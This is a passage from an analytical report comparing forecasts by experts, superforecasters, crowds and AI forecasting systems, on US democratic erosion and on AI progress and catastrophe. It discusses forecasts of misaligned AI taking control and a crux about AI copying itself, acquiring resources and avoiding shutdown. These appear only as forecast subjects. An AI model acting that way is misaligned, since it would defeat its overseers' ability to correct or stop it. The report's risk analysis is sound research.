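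| Event | Experts, corrected | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more losing candidates for governor or senator refuse to concede, 2025–26 | 14 | 17 | 42 | 26 | 37 |
| An official tells federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order, 2027–28 | 24 | 45 | 11 | 15 | 17 |
| The same, 2025–26 | not asked | 19 | 8 | 67 | 14 |
| The Justice Department declines to act on a contempt referral, 2025–26 | not asked | 24 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
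| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, 2025–26 | not asked | 3 | 5 | 98 | 61 |
| A senior military leader joins a campaign or takes a civilian executive post, 2025–26 | not asked | 7 | 24 | 100 | 99 |

For the two least likely events that the experts considered, the forecasts ranged from 4% to 11% for the suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) in 2027–28, and from 2% to 5% for blocking or removing a nominee for statewide office from the ballot in 2025–26. Bright Line Watch describes disagreement as lowest on these events, which is true in percentage points. But the highest forecasts were about two and a half times the lowest, compared with only 1.3 times for whether the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a leading opponent, where forecasts ranged from 46% to 61%. Someone who acts on probabilities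 above 5% would therefore get conflicting advice about habeas corpus, but not about the investigation.

The lowest Mantic forecast that Bright Line Watch quotes is 5%. This is consistent with the floor in the study by Aitchison and colleagues, who work for Mantic, but the floor may not be the reason for it.

The experts' figures are median forecasts that Bright Line Watch adjusted because the experts' past forecasts had been too pessimistic. It fitted a curve relating the median forecasts in earlier surveys to how often the events happened, then used the curve to adjust the new medians. For example, if events with a median forecast of 30% had happened 15% of the time, a new median of 30% would become 15%.

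This is a sensible use of a track record, and a client could correct C's forecasts in the same way if C had one. But the correction assumes that the experts are as pessimistic now as before, and it needs past cases at each level of probability. For an event such as the suspension of habeas corpus, which did not happen in 2021–22 or 2023–24 (Metaculus, 2025), the low-probability end of the curve has to be estimated from other kinds of event.

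Part of an apparent disagreement can also come from the forecasts' different dates. According to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Mantic's forecasts are from 16 June and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. For events that could happen on any day until the end of 2026, Mantic's forecasts covered 198 days and Metaculus's covered 142. If the daily risk is constant, Mantic's 8% on the court order is equivalent to 5.8% over the shorter period.

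### Disagreements about facts and definitions

The largest gaps in the table have a different cause. Preseen and FutureSearch were almost certain that a senior military leader had joined a campaign, because Nancy Lacore, a retired vice admiral, had filed to run for the House of Representatives in January, less than six months after leaving active duty. Metaculus forecasters had missed this or had not realised that it counted, and still gave the event 7% when the question resolved as yes.

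FutureSearch also gave 92% to a question about large government contracts for firms that had paid groups linked to the president, while Metaculus forecasters gave it 13%. This question too resolved as yes, because of a contract that FutureSearch had cited.

Here the AI systems were plainly better than the crowd at searching the record and comparing it with the rules. But by doing the same thing on four other questions, they arrived at high probabilities where Bright Line Watch did not think the evidence was sufficient. On one of these, about the loss of a state law, Preseen gave 98% and Metaculus gave 3%. If that question resolves as no, Preseen's Brier score on it will be 0.96, almost the worst possible.

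The Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecasts were much closer for 2027–28, where disagreements over past facts can't arise. Their correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.30 for 2025–26. A decision maker who sees forecasts of 3% and 98% should first check whether the two forecasters have read the question in the same way, because if they haven't, neither reading supports the average of about 50%.

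Some differences remain after this check. The AI forecasters often relied on different history in their explanations. For investigations of political opponents, one base rate came from the decades since the Watergate scandal and another from 2025 and 2026 alone.

### What the midterm elections have settled

By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events the index tracked for 2025–26 had happened, including the five that Metaculus forecasters had thought most likely. The questions about the November midterms will take longer to resolve. A question can resolve as yes as soon as the event happens, but as no only once the event becomes impossible or the period ends on 31 December.

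The AI systems and the other forecasters disagree most clearly about whether losing candidates would refuse to concede. A party that would pay for extra legal staff at a probability above 20% would have done so on any of the three AI forecasts, but not on the experts' or Metaculus's. Past results do little to show which forecast is better. Metaculus records that the event did not happen in 2021–22 or 2023–24, but even if Mantic's 42% were right for every election, there would be about a one-in-three chance of two in a row without it.

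Bright Line Watch's question requires two or more refusals to concede by major-party candidates in competitive races, and by late November the evidence was mixed. The *New York Times*, as quoted in Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026), suggested that failing to concede may have become more common than ever. KSAL's *Masterson Calls For “Another Look”* reports that Ty Masterson, the Republican candidate for governor of Kansas, trailed by 5,557 votes the morning after the election and wanted the state to check the count. Counting was still under way, so this was not yet a refusal. In Alaska, Senator Dan Sullivan conceded on 24 November, the day after the state certified his defeat, according to Hanson's *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes* (2026).

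Either answer will be weak evidence about who forecasts better. A yes would favour Mantic over the experts by 3 to 1, and a no would favour the experts by about 1.5 to 1.

Alaska also came close to a much less likely event, a court blocking certification of a statewide result because of fraud. On another question, Metaculus (2025) showed a 14% chance of this for 2025–26 in October 2025 and 9% by June 2026. A second man named Dan Sullivan was on the Alaska ballot, which President Trump called voter fraud, and the Justice Department sued to block certification. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Loser Finally Concedes in Message Sent From 3900 Miles Away* (2026) reports that the second Sullivan won too few votes to affect the result, and that the department later asked an appeals court to dismiss its suit as moot. Certification went ahead. If the question resolves as no, a forecaster's score will be the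 same as if nobody had tried to block certification, although the attempt is evidence about the risk at the next election.

### Forecasts that depend on an earlier event

Bright Line Watch separated attempts from successes. It asked the experts, Preseen and FutureSearch to assume that each of the six events had happened and say what would follow. Multiplying the chance of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds gives the chance of a successful attempt.

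The experts thought success was more likely in some cases than others. If a losing candidate refused to concede, they gave a 27% chance that the winner would not be sworn in by the end of January. If the president announced a suspension of habeas corpus, they gave a 60% chance that it would take effect for at least a day. Bright Line Watch suspects that the first figure is too high, since the same experts have been too pessimistic before, but it has no past conditional forecasts that it could use to calculate a correction.

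Forecasters can agree on the overall probability of an outcome but disagree about the steps leading to it. The experts put the chance that an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition politician would be announced and charges would follow at 39%, compared with 34% for Preseen and 36% for FutureSearch. But the experts gave the announcement a probability of about 49% and charges after an announcement 79%, while one of the AI systems put both at about 60%. A client who could prevent the announcement, or who learned that it had happened, would get noticeably different advice from the experts than from that system.

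Some of the answers may not have been conditional. FutureSearch's explanation for one of them shows that it had not assumed the event, and Bright Line Watch thinks people may have made the same mistake. The error matters most when the event is unlikely. Suppose an accident has a 5% chance of happening and a 60% chance of becoming a catastrophe if it does, so the overall risk of catastrophe is 3%. If a forecaster is asked for the conditional probability but gives the overall risk, multiplying that 3% by 5% gives 0.15%, which is twenty times too low and falls below a 0.5% threshold that the correct figure exceeds. A client can guard against this by also asking for the overall probability and checking that the numbers are consistent.

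Conditional forecasts also build a track record very slowly, because researchers can score them only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 5% chance, 100 questions yield about five scores. When B was right, it took an average of 73 scored questions to separate B's 2% from A's 0.1%, and getting that many scores would take about 1,460 conditional questions.

### Outcomes years away

For 2027–28, the three AI forecasters gave different average probabilities across all the questions: FutureSearch 42%, Mantic 34% and Preseen 31%. FutureSearch gave eight events a probability of 88% or more, Preseen gave one and Mantic none. No outcomes are known yet, so we can't tell whose probabilities are at the right level. The high correlation with Metaculus doesn't show this either, because the AI systems may have read the public forecasts there.

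The results of Merrill and colleagues are a reason not to assume that the models that forecast best in the short term will also forecast best for distant dates. In the measles test, more capable models did better than less capable ones two weeks ahead, no better at eight weeks and worse from twelve weeks on. These periods are short compared with the years that a forecast of catastrophe covers, and the pattern may occur only when growth is accelerating. But pandemics and some other disasters also begin with accelerating growth.

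Simulated worlds could eventually provide enough rare events to test forecasts against. Merrill and colleagues used 55 game worlds, too few for very rare events, but researchers could replay a game thousands of times from the same turn and count how often a civilization collapses. An event with a true probability of 0.1% would happen about ten times in 10,000 runs, enough to tell whether 0.1% or 2% was the better forecast. Researchers could also test conditional forecasts by starting a war in half the runs and comparing them with the rest. A good result would show that a system can estimate small risks in a world with fixed rules, but a real catastrophe may come about in a way that the simulation's rules don't include.

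## Conflicting forecasts about AI progress and AI catastrophe

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe differ by as much as A's and C's do, and some of the people who made them now have a track record on shorter-term questions about AI. Most of the evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and the studies that followed it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

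The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. Ezra Karger, who led the study, described the procedure in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams so that the two sides could argue. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and revised its own again.

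Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, and the organisers paid cash prizes to those whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay prizes for accuracy, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and scored better the closer they came. This rewards knowledge of other people's opinions. Someone who puts a risk at 20% but correctly predicts that most superforecasters will say 0.4% gets a good score whatever the true risk is.

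Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the final medians. Here, "catastrophe" means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' forecast as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
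| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

(Some summaries give 6% and 1% for extinction caused by AI. Those are the experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction from any cause.)

The groups disagreed most about the near future and about extinction, the most extreme outcome. Suppose a precaution is justified when the risk it addresses has more than a 0.5% chance of occurring this century. Both groups' forecasts would justify a precaution against catastrophe, but only the experts' forecast of 3% would justify one that protected solely against extinction, since the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Matt Clancy faced this problem in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of science against the danger of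 biological catastrophes. He treated the tournament's forecasts as the best available, but his results depended heavily on which group's he used.

Both groups put the probability of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts' forecasts were not higher for every risk. Karger thinks the groups agreed because history provides a base rate for such events. History is less helpful for forecasting extinction through nuclear war, which the experts put at about 0.5% and the superforecasters at 0.07%.

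Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or something equally transformative, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Under that assumption, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters', down from nine times. The comparison is rough because the later question asked about extinction from any cause.

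### Why discussion did not bring the groups together

Before any discussion, the median forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 6% for the AI experts and 0.5% for the superforecasters. At the end they were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points fell by about half, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The experts moved more by either measure. Karger called persuasion "largely a wash" overall and warned against reading much into the change, since the forecasters had influenced one another and AI was in the news at the time.

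Teams disagreed about whether advanced AI would come soon and what it could do. Those who thought extinction unlikely argued that people in remote places would be hard to kill, that humans would defend themselves, and that past predictions about AI had a poor record. Those who thought it more likely listed several possible means, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI system might need to succeed only once. Few of these arguments were backed by data that could change an opponent's mind. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

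Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the result puzzling if participants weighed evidence like ideal statisticians. They argue that it is less puzzling if participants looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that participants who were very worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. This evidence covers only the worried participants, but those who dismissed the risk were presumably also tempted to favor their existing beliefs.

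The format may also have discouraged agreement. The teams had 59 questions to discuss, mostly in written comments, and some participants later said they would have preferred to focus on a few central disputes. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Neither group was a random sample, so either median could be too high or too low to represent its profession. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement, so this could have raised the experts' median. But Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy to take part, and three superforecasters told him they had declined because they thought the risks too small to be interesting.

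### The adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a single subject, AI risk. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. According to the institute's summary of its report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven "concerned" domain experts for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours.

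Two groups, one skeptical of AI risk and one concerned about it, forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. But the organisers chose people who strongly disagreed, so the size of the gap is not evidence of how widely forecasters in general differ.

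Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe. In a good crux, the sides expect different answers, and at least one side is willing to change its forecast a lot. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 20% thinks there is a 40% chance that testers will find a dangerous ability in AI systems by 2030. This person would move to 35% if testers found it and to 10% if they didn't, for a weighted average of 20%. A skeptic who gives the finding only a 1% chance would expect the concerned person to end up close to 10%, and so would expect about half the disagreement to disappear.

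The best crux the participants found was much weaker. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The skeptics thought there was about a 1% chance that the answer would be yes. If it was, their forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it wasn't, their forecast would hardly change, because they already expected that answer.

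AI's economic effects and its progress on many ordinary tasks turned out to be poor cruxes, so a client who waits for such evidence to bring the two sides into agreement by 2030 will likely be disappointed.

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics a 30% chance, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

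The institute concludes that the groups disagreed largely about timing, but timing can't be the whole explanation because the thousand-year question also covered more outcomes. If the skeptics had spread their 30% evenly over the period, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, about 19 times their forecast of an existential catastrophe by then. They must have thought either that most of the danger would come later or that most bad outcomes would fall short of an existential catastrophe.

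Some differences went beyond AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps. Both starting points are reasonable for estimating a base rate, but they lead to very different numbers, and no record of resolved questions shows which is the better comparison for AI.

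### Percentages, odds and examples

The numbers may be less reliable than they look. As part of the tournament, the institute surveyed members of the public and found median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and experts' medians. The researchers then asked again, requesting odds in the form "1 in X" and giving examples of events with known small probabilities. The medians became 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

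Since 2% is 1 in 50, the second AI figure is 600,000 times lower than the first. If a precaution were worth taking only when the risk exceeded 0.5%, the same people would support it when asked one way and reject it by a wide margin when asked the other way.

The new figures are not necessarily better. The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so this comparison doesn't show which mattered more. When they removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number left on the list. These people seem to mean "very unlikely" and to choose a number based on the scale or examples they see. They may answer 1% or 2% on a percentage scale, but one in a million when they see the odds of a lightning strike.

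By September 2024 the institute had not repeated this experiment with superforecasters or experts. Both groups probably depend less on such cues, since many experts had already settled on a number and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, but the cues probably still affect them. The tournament gave participants material listing seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. Even if careful wording lowered the experts' answers by only a factor of ten, from 3% to 0.3%, it would reverse the advice at a 0.5% threshold.

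AI researchers' forecasts also depend on how questions are worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of people who publish AI research, reports substantial framing effects and counts them as evidence against the accuracy of its forecasts. It still argues that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make informed guesses because they know the technology, and that their answers should be considered alongside trends in computing, economic analysis and the views of skilled forecasters.

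### The two groups' records after three years

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of these questions concerned AI performance on benchmarks or in competitions. Three were about scores on MATH, a set of difficult school mathematics problems; MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding of long texts. The fourth asked when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

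| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But one cause, the rapid improvement of large language models, drove all four. If they are treated as a single test, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

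Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Among all the groups of participants the institute compared, the most and least accurate differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts' larger errors on climate technology help to explain why their lead on AI did not carry over to the full set of questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

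On these questions, the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. The AI and climate experts were different people, so the same person need not have expected fast progress in both fields. Still, the pattern suggests that the experts may have forecast AI better for a reason other than superior knowledge. People who choose to work on a technology may tend to expect it to advance quickly, so they will look well informed whenever it does.

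Two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, did at least as well as individual participants. They succeeded partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change method would give every unprecedented catastrophe a probability of zero, so its good score shows that such questions do little to test the judgment needed by a client worried about disasters.

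The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median also beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat a forecast that extended the existing trend. Pooling improved accuracy, as it did in the disease hubs, but both groups' pooled forecasts of AI progress were still too low because most participants had underestimated it.

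### What becomes of the better record

Following the group with the better record doesn't work here, because neither group has a better record overall. The questions about AI alone favor the experts' forecast of 3%, while the superforecasters' earlier success with political and economic questions favors their forecast of 0.38%. Choosing between them requires a judgment about which past questions are relevant, and the scores don't settle that.

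The institute also compared individuals' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks across both groups. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, which gave a client little basis for choosing an estimate by following the most accurate people. With 169 people, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.15 to be significant, so the study can't rule out a weak connection.

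Before the outcomes were known, Karger had expected a muddled result because people who disagreed about long-term risk had made surprisingly similar short-term forecasts. When two forecasters make the same short-term forecast, the outcome provides no evidence about which of them is right about long-term risk.

Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers, seems to offer another way to choose. The fifth of superforecasters who did best at this task had a median of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the best fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24%. Both are below the superforecasters' overall median. Some evidence suggests that people who are good at this task are also more accurate on short-term questions, which would be a reason to trust the lower numbers. However, the best fifth of the experts was only five people. Hadshar also points out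 that superforecasters beat experts at the task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may just have known each other's opinions.

Other forecasters with strong records have given much higher estimates. A comment on the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cites Samotsvety, a group known for success in forecasting competitions. Thirteen of its members estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with its makers', would take control by 2100. People might survive a takeover, unlike extinction, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 25% and 0.38%. A client looking for the forecasters with the best record can therefore find a respectable group on either side.

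### Dates for powerful AI

Forecasts of AI capabilities resolve sooner than forecasts of catastrophe, and several groups regularly update their capability forecasts. These groups appear to disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different events.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 80% for the chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives by 2100, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. An 80% chance of arrival, with half of it falling before 2050, means only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

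On Metaculus's list of AGI questions in July 2026, forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first requires a single system to pass a short list of tests, including holding a conversation and playing an old video game. The second adds harder tests, including physically assembling a complicated model car from instructions. A system could meet the first definition while remaining worse than good professionals at most jobs. A system could also meet the institute's definition of AGI but fail Metaculus's second definition because it lacked an adequate robot.

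The AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, focuses on the automated coder, an AI system that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. This could arrive years before AI outperforms lawyers, accountants and managers, and the group's forecasts depend on how quickly AI systems become able to complete longer tasks. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time for the length of these tasks at 4 to 4.5 months, compared with an average of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Progress from tasks that take a person two working days to tasks that take a month would take about 14 months at the newer rate, rather than nearly two years at the older one.

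Suppose three forecasters give dates of 2028, 2032 and 2050. If they mean weakly general AI, Metaculus's general AI and the institute's AGI, respectively, all three could be right. Averaging the dates would give 2037, which would not be a forecast for any of the three. A survey of AI authors found that definitions matter even when they seem equivalent. Respondents expected AI to automate all occupations decades later than they expected it to outperform people at all tasks, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

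A forecast can also be hard to interpret even when the event is clearly defined. The institute's panel described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked each member what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of that year. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, originally reported the results as probabilities, including 23% for rapid progress. But a predicted vote share is not a probability, because someone who is 51% sure that 30% of panelists will choose the slow scenario and someone who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its description of the results. A client who had compared the original 23% with an action threshold would have mistaken a predicted vote share for a probability.

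Different definitions of AGI do not fully explain the conflicting forecasts. In 2022 the tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%. On the institute's panel in 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was slightly earlier than the experts'. The questions and participants differed, so this comparison does not precisely measure how far anyone's views moved, but superforecasters no longer stand out as the group that expects slow progress.

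### Two readings of the underestimates

The forecasts of 2022 were too low on all four AI questions, and how much to correct today's forecasts depends on why.

On one reading, the forecasters made a single large mistake that need not recur. The tournament closed to new forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Most participants had not expected language models to improve so quickly, and this affected their forecasts for every benchmark. A forecaster who misses one development may be well calibrated after learning about it. If so, adjusting the 2026 forecasts further would correct the same mistake twice.

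On the other reading, the usual method does not suit this field. Forecasters who start from how often large changes have happened in the past will usually expect little change. When performance grows exponentially, their forecasts are repeatedly too low, because each revision starts from the latest level and again allows for too little growth.

Forecasts made after 2022 can help distinguish these explanations. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the institute's survey about when AI would beat the benchmark's human baseline. The median forecasts were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By July 2026 the institute considered parity likely. Parity is not a clear win, and the baseline has the weaknesses described earlier, but AI reached it sooner than these dates would suggest. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think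 About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These forecasters already knew about ChatGPT and its successors, so a single surprise in 2022 doesn't explain why their forecasts were too low again. That modestly favours the second explanation. But if unbiased forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low in each period, they would be too low twice in a row a quarter of the time. Critics and journalists are also more likely to notice a benchmark that AI has beaten early than one on which progress has stalled.

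The second explanation also needs a qualification, because a trend is itself a kind of base rate, and extending the current trend did better than individual participants in the accuracy study. Treating the present level of performance as normal was the method that failed. For AI benchmarks over the next year or two, extending the trend therefore seems a better starting point than assuming little will change. It becomes less reliable over longer periods, as it did for models that extended epidemic curves past their peaks. The climate results are a reason not to apply the same correction to other technologies, since both groups' forecasts of those were too optimistic.

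The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. If the AI forecasts are too high about as often as too low, the forecasters will have learned from the first surprise. If nearly all of them are again too low, the case for a systematic correction will be much stronger.

### Whether AI forecasters share the error

Published scores for AI forecasters don't show whether they underestimate AI progress as human forecasters do, because the scores mix questions about AI with questions about elections, prices and sport. It is therefore unclear whether using an AI forecaster would avoid this bias.

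AI forecasting systems may well share human forecasters' error, because they learned from texts that described AI as it was months or years earlier, and many of their searches lead to human forecasts or market prices. If those forecasts and prices are too low, a system that follows them will also forecast too low, and its agreement with the human crowd will add almost no evidence.

Some systems may make the opposite error. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, more capable models detected accelerating growth and set some of their upper estimates far too high. A client could test for both errors by giving the system AI benchmark questions that have just resolved, limiting it to pages saved before the outcome, and checking whether its forecasts were too high or too low. A system that passed would have a useful record on benchmarks but no record on catastrophe.

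### From capability to catastrophe

People who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate its dangers, because the probability of an AI catastrophe is the probability of powerful AI multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if powerful AI exists. Benchmark results are evidence about the first probability, and both sides of the adversarial collaboration already agreed on it. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Dividing each group's forecast of catastrophe by these figures gives the probability of catastrophe if powerful AI exists, which is about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. These results are approximate because the forecasts are medians, and they assume that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe. If the skeptics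 became certain that powerful AI was coming, their forecast of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

The tournament's superforecasters were more sensitive to assumptions about AI progress. When they assumed AGI by 2070, their median probability of extinction rose from 0.225% to 1%, enough to cross a 0.5% threshold. Surprisingly fast progress can therefore change a decision if the low estimate behind it depended on slow progress. A client needs to find out whether a low forecast depends on slow progress, and can do so by asking separately for the probability of AGI and the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

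Faster progress might also change the second part. If powerful AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2070, researchers have less time to make it safe, and there are more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. But early progress can alarm people while the systems are still manageable. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates of catastrophe during the collaboration. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had been paying more attention to the risk since the release of GPT-4, a more capable model than any available when the tournament began.

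## Acting when the probabilities disagree

A client may have to decide whether to take the precaution before any evidence shows which of A, B or C is right. A's 0.1% is the probability of disaster if A's reasoning is sound, so the client also has to allow for the chance that A has made a mistake.

### The argument from model error

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the calculation for scientific reports on catastrophic risks. Let X be the catastrophe and S the event that the report's argument is sound. Then

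P(X) = P(X | S) × P(S) + P(X | not S) × P(not S)

In their example, a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so a smaller figure in the report would make almost no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a black-hole disaster, but no human argument is reliable enough for a client to adopt that number.

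Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.

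A's forecast is much larger than one in a billion, but the formula still applies. Suppose that if A is wrong, the best estimate is the mean of B's 2% and C's 10%, which is 6%. If a client's confidence in A is *t*, the probability of disaster is 0.1% × *t* + 6% × (1 − *t*). This is below the 0.5% action threshold only if *t* is above 5.5/5.9, or about 93%. A client who is 90% sure of A gets 0.69% and should buy the precaution.

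| Probability of disaster if A is wrong | Confidence in A needed to justify doing nothing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 56% |
| 2% (B's forecast) | 79% |
| 6% (mean of B and C) | 93% |
| 10% (C's forecast) | 96% |

One objection is that the first column is a guess. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what probability to use when an argument fails. A flawed argument can also still reach roughly the right conclusion. An American accelerator ran for five years on a safety report with a gap in its reasoning, and when two researchers corrected the gap, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. If A has misjudged one step, the true figure might be 0.2%, which wouldn't justify a jump to 6%. Falling back on B and C also assumes that their arguments are sound.

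Ord and colleagues have two replies. The first is that when a report's figure is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt can only raise it. That is convincing for one in a billion but less so for 0.1%, since many disasters have true probabilities below 0.1%. The second is to ask how low the guess would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Geneva collider, and the collider's safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of destroying the world given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Anyone who wants to proceed then has to defend a figure that low. A client who wants to follow A faces a similar question in the table above.

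A second, independent argument reduces the need to guess. If A's argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the event's probability is 6% if it is, the client should use 1.28%. Suppose another argument, from different evidence, also leads to 0.1% and also has a 20% chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is 4%, and the client's figure falls to 0.34%, below the threshold. But a second forecaster who reads the same reports as A and makes the same assumptions adds little protection.

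### Three rules for several probabilities

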